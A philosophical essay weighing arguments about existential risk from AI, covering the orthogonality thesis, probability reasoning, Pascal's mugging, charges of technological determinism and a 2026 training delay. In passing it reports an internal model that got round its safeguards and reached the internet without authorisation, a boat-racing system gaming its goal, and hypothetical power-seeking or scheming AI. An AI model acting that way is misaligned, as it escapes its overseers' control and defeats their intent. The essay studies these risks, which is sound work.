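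The two premises also use different kinds of possibility. "A realistic prospect" means something that people may well build, while Bostrom's thesis is about logical possibility. Together, the premises show at most that people may build a superintelligence and that a murderous one is logically possible. On Arbital, Yudkowsky says he means orthogonality to be true in practice and not just by definition. That version of the thesis would make the two premises fit together better, but it would still be a claim about what can exist.

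Probabilities combine more usefully than possibilities. For any two claims A and B, the chance that both are true is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). If there is an 80% chance that people will build superintelligence by some date and a 70% chance that the most powerful AI system at that date will have dangerous goals, there is at least a 50% chance of both. If the figures are 50% and 30%, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 30%, and we would need to know how the two claims are related to narrow that range.

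### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon object instead that, on a charitable reading, each premise is true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while in the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. This change of meaning would make the argument invalid, as it would if "bank" meant a river bank in one premise and a high-street bank in the other.

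They then consider what follows if "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a much more intelligent being should be able to as well. Someone raised to count grains of sand might come to see that as a waste of a life. On this reading, the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new support.

Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already have superhuman skill of this kind, and they are harmless because they never consider anything outside the game. To become dangerous, a program would have to take outside facts into account, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what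 the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a program that could think like the general wouldn't also consider whether winning at Go was worth killing everyone.

Häggström replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence, including the ability to take a wider view, that could not serve some goal. A Go-playing superintelligence could certainly consider the proposition that keeping promises is better than breaking them, but it would not necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes the ability to reject falsehoods. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

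Müller and Cannon would say that "better" does not mean that, and Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that could motivate any intelligent agent. Otherwise, his argument seems stronger. An agent can think about a goal from outside without giving it up. Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes give up a goal after thinking about it this way, but this shows only that an intelligent agent can revise its goals, not that it must.

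Häggström also reports Armstrong's suggestion that an AI's goals, if they change as it reflects, may settle at one of a few stable points, some good for people and some terrible. This falls between the orthogonality thesis, under which almost any goal could be a stable point, and the view that morality compels every intelligent agent, under which there is only one. If Armstrong's suggestion is right, designers would have less choice than the thesis implies, and would have to make sure that the AI started near one of the good points.

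### What "poses a risk" can mean

Even if Häggström is right about intelligence, the conclusion that superintelligent AI "poses an existential risk" could mean that the probability of extinction is above zero, that it is high enough to worry about, or that extinction is likely. Häggström chooses the weakest meaning, defining a risk as a nonzero probability that something will go wrong. He isn't certain that moral truths would save us, so by this definition some risk remains.

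Häggström's short argument for a nonzero risk is valid as long as there is also some chance of catastrophe if moral truths do not save us. Its conclusion is very modest, though, since a reader could accept every step and still put the risk at one in a billion. Häggström explains in a footnote that by "nonzero" he does not mean "very small", and that his own estimate for the next 100 years is around 10%, like that of the philosopher Toby Ord. The reasoning behind that figure is in a separate book.

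### How much a proof of possibility can change a forecast

Cooper claims that arguments for theoretical possibility have "virtually no bearing" on what is likely. That is too strong, because some people's forecasts rest partly on the belief that a dangerous superintelligence is impossible.

Suppose someone is 60% confident that high intelligence guarantees good goals. They also think that if there is no such guarantee, there is a 10% chance that the first superintelligence will have dangerous goals. Their overall estimate is:

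P(dangerous) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%

A sound proof of the orthogonality thesis then appears, and it covers dangerous goals. This rules out the guarantee, so the estimate rises to 10%. The proof can't justify a higher estimate, because the 10% already assumed there was no guarantee. Raising it to 20% would take different evidence, for example about what training produces or how often tests miss a dangerous system.

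| Confidence that intelligence guarantees good goals | Estimate before the proof | Estimate after the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 4% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10% |

The proof makes a large difference to the person in the bottom row and none to the person in the top row. This may explain why the thesis surprises some people and seems obvious to others. In the discussion of Cooper's essay, one commenter thought it pointless to tell Caplan about orthogonality, since no sane person would deny that an unfriendly AI is logically possible. Another replied that plenty of clever people expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to be benevolent by default. Both can be right, but the proof affects only the belief that benevolence is guaranteed. Someone who thinks that intelligent systems will usually be good can accept it without changing their forecast.

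A proof of orthogonality could even lower someone's estimate of the danger. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that a superintelligence is guaranteed to have good goals, a 10% chance that it is guaranteed to have bad ones (perhaps because every superintelligence would end up caring only about its own survival), and a 30% chance that neither is guaranteed. If the chance of danger without a guarantee is again 10%, their overall estimate is 10% + 3% = 13%. The orthogonality thesis rules out both guarantees, so a proof of it would lower their estimate to 10%.

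### Risks that may turn out to be zero

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk". They mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, and that further research or observation could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course to hit the Earth or it wasn't. The 2% reflected the limits of the measurements, and more measurements resolved the matter. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and better measurements can't remove it.

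The 4% estimate above mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. It combines a 60% chance that the true risk is zero with a 40% chance that it is 10%. Philosophers might, in principle, settle which is correct. If it is 10%, some of the remaining uncertainty may be more like the risk of nuclear war, because it depends on which training methods companies choose and how careful they are. This weakens the comparison with YR4, because the asteroid's path was already fixed, while much about future AI systems is still undecided.

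A speculative risk, as defined, is not necessarily negligible, though the word is also easy to hear that way. A 2% chance of an asteroid strike was worth taking seriously before the measurements came in, even though the true chance was either 0% or 100%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the percentages. They accept probabilities based on records of similar events, as in car insurance, or on a precise model, as in poker. Neither is available for an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. This is an equally good reason to distrust anyone's 10%, including Häggström's, and a figure of 0.01%. The arithmetic is still useful for checking which beliefs a new argument ought to change, whatever numbers a person starts with.

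### Precaution when the probability is low

People often take precautions against unlikely events. Suppose the collapse of a bridge would cost £10 million, an inspection that would reveal any fault in time costs £2,000, and closing the bridge costs £1 million. On cost alone, the inspection is worthwhile if the chance of collapse is above 1 in 5,000, and closure is worthwhile if it is above 1 in 10. The higher the stakes, the lower the probability that justifies acting. Extinction would be worse than any bridge collapse, so a small chance of it could justify an expensive response. Müller and Cannon conclude that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk from AI, but add that they may be wrong and that the loss would be so great that the question is worth investigating.

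Taken too far, this reasoning leads to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it prudent to believe in God. A stranger asks you for £10 and threatens to use magic powers to torture a quadrillion people if you refuse. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that the threat is real. The expected number of victims is still 1,000, so it seems you should pay. If you lower the probability, the stranger can raise the number of victims. Someone who always multiplies a tiny probability by a huge loss will therefore give in to anyone whose threat is extravagant enough.

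An argument for precaution that rests only on the possibility of catastrophe gives the stakes but no probability, so it works just as well for the stranger. It can also support opposite policies, since building superintelligence might kill everyone and failing to build it might leave humanity helpless against some other disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which might help to contain a superintelligence, could also make catastrophe more likely, because many services would depend on the same few systems and share their weaknesses. If we don't know whether a policy raises or lowers the risk, large stakes don't give us a reason to adopt it.

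The Pascal's mugging objection does not work against someone who has reasons for a probability of 1% or 10%. Nobody raised it against the astronomers who kept watching the asteroid 2024 YR4. Häggström explicitly says that he isn't making a Pascalian argument, and the objection doesn't apply to him if he can defend his 10% estimate. There is no agreed point at which a probability becomes too small to act on, and one in a million is a hard case.

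The burden a precaution imposes also matters, as with the bridge. A bare possibility can be enough to justify looking more closely, which takes little effort and may reveal that there is nothing to fear, but restricting who may build powerful AI requires a much better argument. Narayanan and Kapoor support more research on AI risks, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, because these would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They oppose restrictions on who may build powerful AI, partly because they think a government should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

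### The same mistakes in reverse

Sceptics can also infer too much, for example by concluding that the chance of catastrophe is negligible because nobody has shown that it is likely. That gap in the evidence doesn't by itself establish that the chance is small. If an argument for a 50% risk fails, the reasonable estimate is whatever it would have been without the argument, which could be 0.1% or 30%. Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1% or less for scheming is open to this criticism.

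A low estimate needs evidence of its own, and a comment under Cooper's essay offers some. The commenter argues that the game-playing program AlphaZero uses whatever computing power people give it but does not seek more, and that for every Jeff Bezos there is an Edward Witten, a physicist who has devoted himself to his subject without trying to acquire vast resources. The commenter tentatively concludes that we should expect advanced AI to be content with enough. This is the right sort of argument for a forecast because it is about how intelligent systems actually behave. Another reader replied that AlphaZero is not smart enough to think of acquiring resources, and that evolution has made people broadly compatible with one another. These replies weaken the evidence but do not show that advanced AI would be greedy.

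The other mistake is to go from "catastrophe is not inevitable" to "it will not happen". In logic, "not inevitable" has the same meaning as "possibly not":

not □A = ◇(not A)

A sceptic who argues that catastrophe won't happen because it isn't inevitable is making an invalid inference, since even an event with a 99% chance of happening isn't inevitable. An alarmist who argues that catastrophe will happen because it is possible is making the same inference.

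Cooper lists several ways intelligence and good goals might go together. Giving an AI goals compatible with ours might be about as easy as giving it any others. Copying human brains, or imitating evolution, might be the most practical way to build one. An AI might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Cooper finds most of these possibilities plausible but rightly takes no view on how likely they are.

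Cooper thinks the most important consideration may be that software engineers overwhelmingly want not to wipe out the world, which "could outweigh" even great theoretical difficulty. That is possible, and their motivation is a good reason to expect them to try to prevent it. But developers do not always get the behaviour they want. The designers of the boat-racing system wanted it to win the race, and it did something else. A forecast that engineers will succeed therefore also needs evidence about how often developers get the behaviour they want.

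## The charge of technological determinism and the premises it reaches

Whether engineers make AI safe depends partly on what they, their employers and governments decide. Some critics say that arguments for AI risk ignore those decisions and treat powerful AI as inevitable. They call this technological determinism, though they do not all object to the same premise.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies how automated systems affect people, makes the charge in a position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Angela Müller (not the philosopher who wrote with Cannon) and Spielkamp object to accounts in which AI inevitably develops into AGI or superintelligence. They think people start from the speculative idea that AGI will exist with some probability, which then "becomes the given assumption". As a result, governments plan around AGI when they could treat it as "one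 policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided like others". Their objection applies to the prediction that someone will build such systems, which is half of step 4.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject technological determinism, especially "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". This bears on step 5, in which AI systems take power from people. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

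In *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper, Oldenburg and Papyshev look for determinism in three manifesto-like texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote one to warn of human extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote another in praise of unrestrained technological growth. The third comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants research to serve marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev ask whether each text leaves room for people to change course, and they call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic". They object to the argument's conclusion, the catastrophe itself.

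### Which premises depend on what people choose

Critics can fairly accuse a premise's defenders of ignoring human choice only if the truth of the premise depends on what people will choose to do. For example, a town council can affect whether a particular bridge collapses by 2030, but it can't change the fact that bridges can collapse.

| Premise | Does its truth depend on what people will choose? | Can the charge reach it? |
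|---|---|---|
| 1. Highly capable AI systems can have dangerous goals | No | No |
| 2. Most goals give an AI system reasons to seek power | No, but choices determine whether such systems exist and which goals they have | Only if someone uses it as a forecast |
| 3. Training may produce dangerous goals | No, if "may" means "can"; yes, if it means "probably will" | Only on the second reading |
| 4. Companies or governments will build and deploy such systems | Yes | Yes |
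| 5. Those systems will take power, and catastrophe will follow | Partly, because people can prepare defences | Yes, in part |

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, and the same agents would be possible even if nobody ever wrote another program. It therefore doesn't predict what will happen, and calling it determinist would mistake a possibility claim for a forecast. None of these critics calls it determinist. The thesis begins to resemble a prediction only on the statistical reading that Cooper complained about.

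The convergence theorems are also not open to the charge of technological determinism, because they apply only if people build agents that meet their conditions. Someone who used them to predict that AI will seize power would be assuming that people will build such agents, and the charge could apply to that assumption.

The forecast about training depends heavily on the choices people make. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong. Carlsmith already allowed for this in his estimate for scheming by specifying the training methods.

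It isn't a fault for a forecast to depend on choices. A forecast of an election depends on nothing else. The fault would be to treat the outcome as though the choices made no difference. If X is an outcome and *c* is a course of action open to people, then:

P(X) = Σ P(*c*) × P(X | *c*), for every course of action *c*

A determinist about X believes that P(X | *c*) is about the same for every *c*, which is different from believing that P(X) is high. In the bridge example, the chance of collapse was about 72% when an overload was likely, but would have been 1% if the town had kept the lorries off. An inspector who put the chance at 72% with or without lorries would be a determinist about that bridge, and might be right if the foundations had rotted.

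Defenders of arguments for AI risk often point out, rightly, that a probability is not a claim of inevitability. This answers anyone who hears "25%" as "certain", but it doesn't fully answer the charge of determinism, because someone could believe the chance is 25% whatever people do. Amodei describes this view as imagining that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", and rejects it. The same caution applies to boyd's advice to think in probabilities. To avoid determinism, a forecaster also has to say, at least roughly, how the probability would change if people acted differently.

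### "Inevitable, unless"

AlgorithmWatch's example of determinism with "a more pessimist tone" is Yudkowsky's March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Its central claim is conditional: "If we go ahead on this everyone will die." Yudkowsky wants people to "Shut it all down", which would make little sense if he thought AI would arrive whatever they did. He believes the chance of catastrophe is close to 100% if people go ahead and much lower if they stop, so his forecast depends heavily on human choice.

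The article also contains a pessimistic political forecast. Yudkowsky imagines nuclear-armed countries accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large AI training runs. If that happened, he writes, he and his partner would tell each other that "a miracle happened" and that a child called Nina might live. Calling it a miracle implies that he does not expect it. But he can expect people to choose badly without thinking that their choices make no difference.

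So Müller and Spielkamp have confused a conditional claim with a forecast in Yudkowsky's case. Some of their other examples have a similar problem. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI. Strictly, this is a claim about what OpenAI can do, although it was reasonable to read it as a statement of intent, since Altman was trying to build AGI. They also quote MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write that current trends must "effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. This is a condition for life to stay normal, and it doesn't rule out that people could halt the trends.

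Their general complaint is sounder than their examples. They are right to object when someone moves from "AGI has some probability" to "given that AGI is coming", because that turns a possibility into a certainty. But they also criticise people who multiply a 1% chance of extinction by a huge number of future lives, and those people are not treating extinction as inevitable. The two complaints are consistent only if the 1% is the chance of extinction given AGI, and the people who use it have taken AGI itself for granted. Some people may reason like this, but Yudkowsky's article is not an example.

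Oldenburg and Papyshev show the confusion more openly, because they report the condition themselves. They call MIRI's account fatalistic because it has AI development heading for catastrophe "unless urgent, drastic intervention is undertaken". By that standard, a doctor who says a patient will die without an operation is a fatalist. They find determinism in the other two texts on similar grounds. Andreessen expects prosperity if nobody gets in the way of markets, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist it. They even find "a subtle determinism" in the European Union's AI Act, because it sorts AI systems into fixed risk categories in advance. Legislators wrote those categories to change what happens, though the categories may well be too rigid.

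Oldenburg and Papyshev make a better objection in the same paper, which is that MIRI presents its own remedy, a global "off-switch" for the development of superintelligence, as the only one that would work. In the formula, this means that the chance of catastrophe is about the same for every course of action but one. That view does leave people little choice, and it may be wrong, since careful training, stronger defences or a slower pace might also lower the risk. But this is a disagreement about which choices would work, and settling it takes evidence about training and defences.

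Their claim that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark treat AGI as unavoidable concerns a forecast. If the claim is accurate, the charge of determinism applies to the right kind of premise. However, the claim fits Bostrom's completion conjecture poorly, because the conjecture applies only if research continues.

Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription, and they keep the three apart, so they have not confused possibility with prediction. They also give reasons to expect people to stay in control, such as how slowly organisations come to trust a new technology. But the word "determinism" seems misplaced. A town that breaches its own dam can't control where the water goes, but it chose to breach the dam. Similarly, even if a very capable AI could take control from the people who built it, they would have been free not to build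 it. Narayanan and Kapoor have reasons to think that an AI could not take control in this way, but calling the claim determinism does not strengthen those reasons.

### Forecasts that hold choices fixed

A more serious objection is that a forecaster may accept in principle that choices matter but treat them as fixed in practice, by assuming that companies will go on behaving as they do now. Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. Such spending is hardly determinist, since it is meant to change how things turn out. But someone can believe that people can still affect how well superintelligence is aligned while treating the decision to build it as already made, and this partial determinism is easy to miss.

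Competition can make that decision seem closed even when the competitors could change the outcome together. Suppose ten hauliers each want to send a lorry across a bridge that can hold only five. Each can truthfully say that the bridge will be overloaded whatever she does, because the other nine lorries will cross even if hers stays at home. But if five of the hauliers agree to stay at home, the bridge will stand. Each would therefore be wrong to infer that the overload will happen whatever they all do.

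AI companies are in a similar position. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research, rather than concluding that nobody can slow down.

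One company's choice may also affect what the others choose. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which a single company stops its capability research, moves the staff to other work such as alignment, and resumes training if no other company joins. In the bridge example, a haulier who stays at home for a day and tells the others why might persuade four of them to do the same. A forecast that multiplied ten separate probabilities of staying at home would leave out this influence.

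A forecast can also influence the choices it is about. Suppose the council reads an inspector's report before deciding whether to ban lorries. The inspector puts the chance of collapse at 10% and explains that this assumes a ban. The council bans lorries, the chance of an overload falls to 10%, and the chance of collapse is about 10%, as forecast. Suppose instead that the inspector puts the chance of collapse at 72% and adds that the lorries will come anyway. The council gives up on a ban, the chance of an overload rises to 80%, and the chance of collapse is about 72%, again as forecast.

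The bridge is the same in both cases, and both forecasts are accurate once the council has read them. If *g*(*f*) is the true probability after a forecaster announces *f*, an accurate public forecast is any number for which:

*f* = *g*(*f*)

There can be more than one such number, so a forecaster who turns out to be right may have helped to bring the outcome about. A forecast can also help to prevent the outcome it predicts. A forecast of 72% might frighten the council into closing the bridge, in which case the inspector's forecast would have been useful even though it was wrong.

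Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It can be both because, if people gave up and doom followed, the prediction of doom would have come true, but the claim that nothing could have prevented it would still be false. In the same essay, though, Amodei describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "inevitable". He treats the outcome as open and the arrival of the technology as settled. Müller and Spielkamp object to this pattern, and Amodei is a better example of it than Yudkowsky.

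Nobody has shown which effect warnings about AI have had overall. Yudkowsky clearly hopes that his will lead people to prevent what he predicts, although a reader could decide that there is no point in working for a miracle. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that determinist stories narrow the range of policies that governments consider, but they say they have not traced how such stories reach policymakers. The worry is reasonable but for now rests more on plausibility than on evidence.

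Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating which choices they are holding fixed. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project said their forecast for 2027 assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so readers can see that such a slowdown could make it false.

### A determinist essay by developers

Some writers do claim that choices make no difference. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, do so in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). Müller and Spielkamp end their paper by saying almost the opposite, that the future of AI "is not written in the stars".

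Barnett and colleagues say that physical constraints and economic incentives mean the course of civilisation "has already been fixed", at least to a first approximation. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, including AI that entirely replaces human workers, in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now".

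Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, as the Spanish did.

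This is good evidence that individual inventors matter less than their biographers think. Without Bell, we would still have telephones. But it is evidence about what happens when one person stops and everyone else carries on, which is the case the haulier describes with "whatever I do". It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone able to build something agreed not to, or if governments stopped them. The sample is also biased, because inventions that people could have made but never did leave no patent filings to count.

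Barnett and colleagues do consider cases in which people held back from a technology. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity were good substitutes, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery also failed, as did American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues conclude that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

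With these exceptions, the thesis covers only one class of technologies, which is narrower than the picture of the stream suggests. The nuclear example supports only part of it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so choices and treaties have had some influence on who holds them, even though they did not prevent the weapons from being invented. Barnett and colleagues also accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology. That is a large concession for AI risk, because a delay that lasted until researchers knew how to make powerful AI safe would be nearly as good as prevention.

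Drago (2025), the founder of another AI company, makes a related reply in *Technocalvinism*. He rejects "total technological determinism" and argues that people can achieve differential technological development, speeding up some technologies relative to others. If he is right, people can partly choose the order of inventions, which matters a great deal if one invention makes another safer. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the Mechanize essay leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but thinks that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its path through the possible technologies.

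Barnett and colleagues are about as confident as Yudkowsky, but they think no decision will make much difference, while he thinks one decision would make nearly all the difference. They also welcome the outcome they predict. Their essay ends by inviting readers to "help accelerate the inevitable" and mentioning that the company is hiring software engineers. Anyone who takes the job because they believe automation is coming anyway will bring it slightly closer, so Barnett and colleagues are using their forecast to recruit people who will help make it come true.

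The charge of determinism fits this essay almost perfectly. Barnett and colleagues predict medical cures and abundance, which shows that determinism has no special connection with arguments for AI risk.

### What a six-week delay can show

Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model is a small test of whether choices affect the course of AI. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. It was partly meant to improve security around the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also reassigned more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance capabilities.

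OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models that September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

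The AI Futures Project's median estimate of the effect is two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks, although Lifland, who wrote up the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small partly because Anthropic has delayed one training run but continued its research.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such waits would delay superintelligence. The table compares its figures with Lifland's. The figures for waits assume that developers repeat the waits as AI improves.

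| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
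| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei hoped that slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. None of these measures comes close to that. Even the 126 days is only about a third of a year, and it would take well over a hundred delays like the current one to make a year.

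If the pause was genuine, the decision does establish the possibility claim that a leading developer can voluntarily delay training its next model, at some disadvantage to itself, without an accident forcing it to. One case is enough to show that this is possible. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and been about to move on to later stages anyway, in which case the decision would have changed little. Another commenter replied that such a public announcement of a fake pause would probably lead someone inside the company to expose it.

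The estimated delay of two to three days cannot show that choices hardly matter, because it is the effect of a small choice, and the same researchers expect larger choices to have larger effects. The estimate also comes from a model, and nobody will ever observe when dangerous capabilities would have arrived without the delay. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's.

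The estimate of two or three days also covers only when capabilities arrive. Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, and if the extra weeks and transferred staff achieve that, the risk could fall even if capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Predicting whether they will achieve it requires a separate forecast.

Barnett and colleagues could accept this case, since they allow that people can delay a technology. Kulveit could accept it too, as a first step towards better coordination. A long halt that all the leading developers kept to would be much harder for Barnett and colleagues to explain. It would count against Kulveit's view if determined attempts at such a halt kept failing.

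Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In calling it infeasible, he treats other people's choices as fixed. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Both think that choices affect the risk, and they disagree partly about how other governments would respond if asked to slow down.

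They also disagree about how much the available choices can achieve. Amodei writes that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks that very small risks would require many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. Even if Amodei is right that people can make the risks very small, it doesn't follow that they will.
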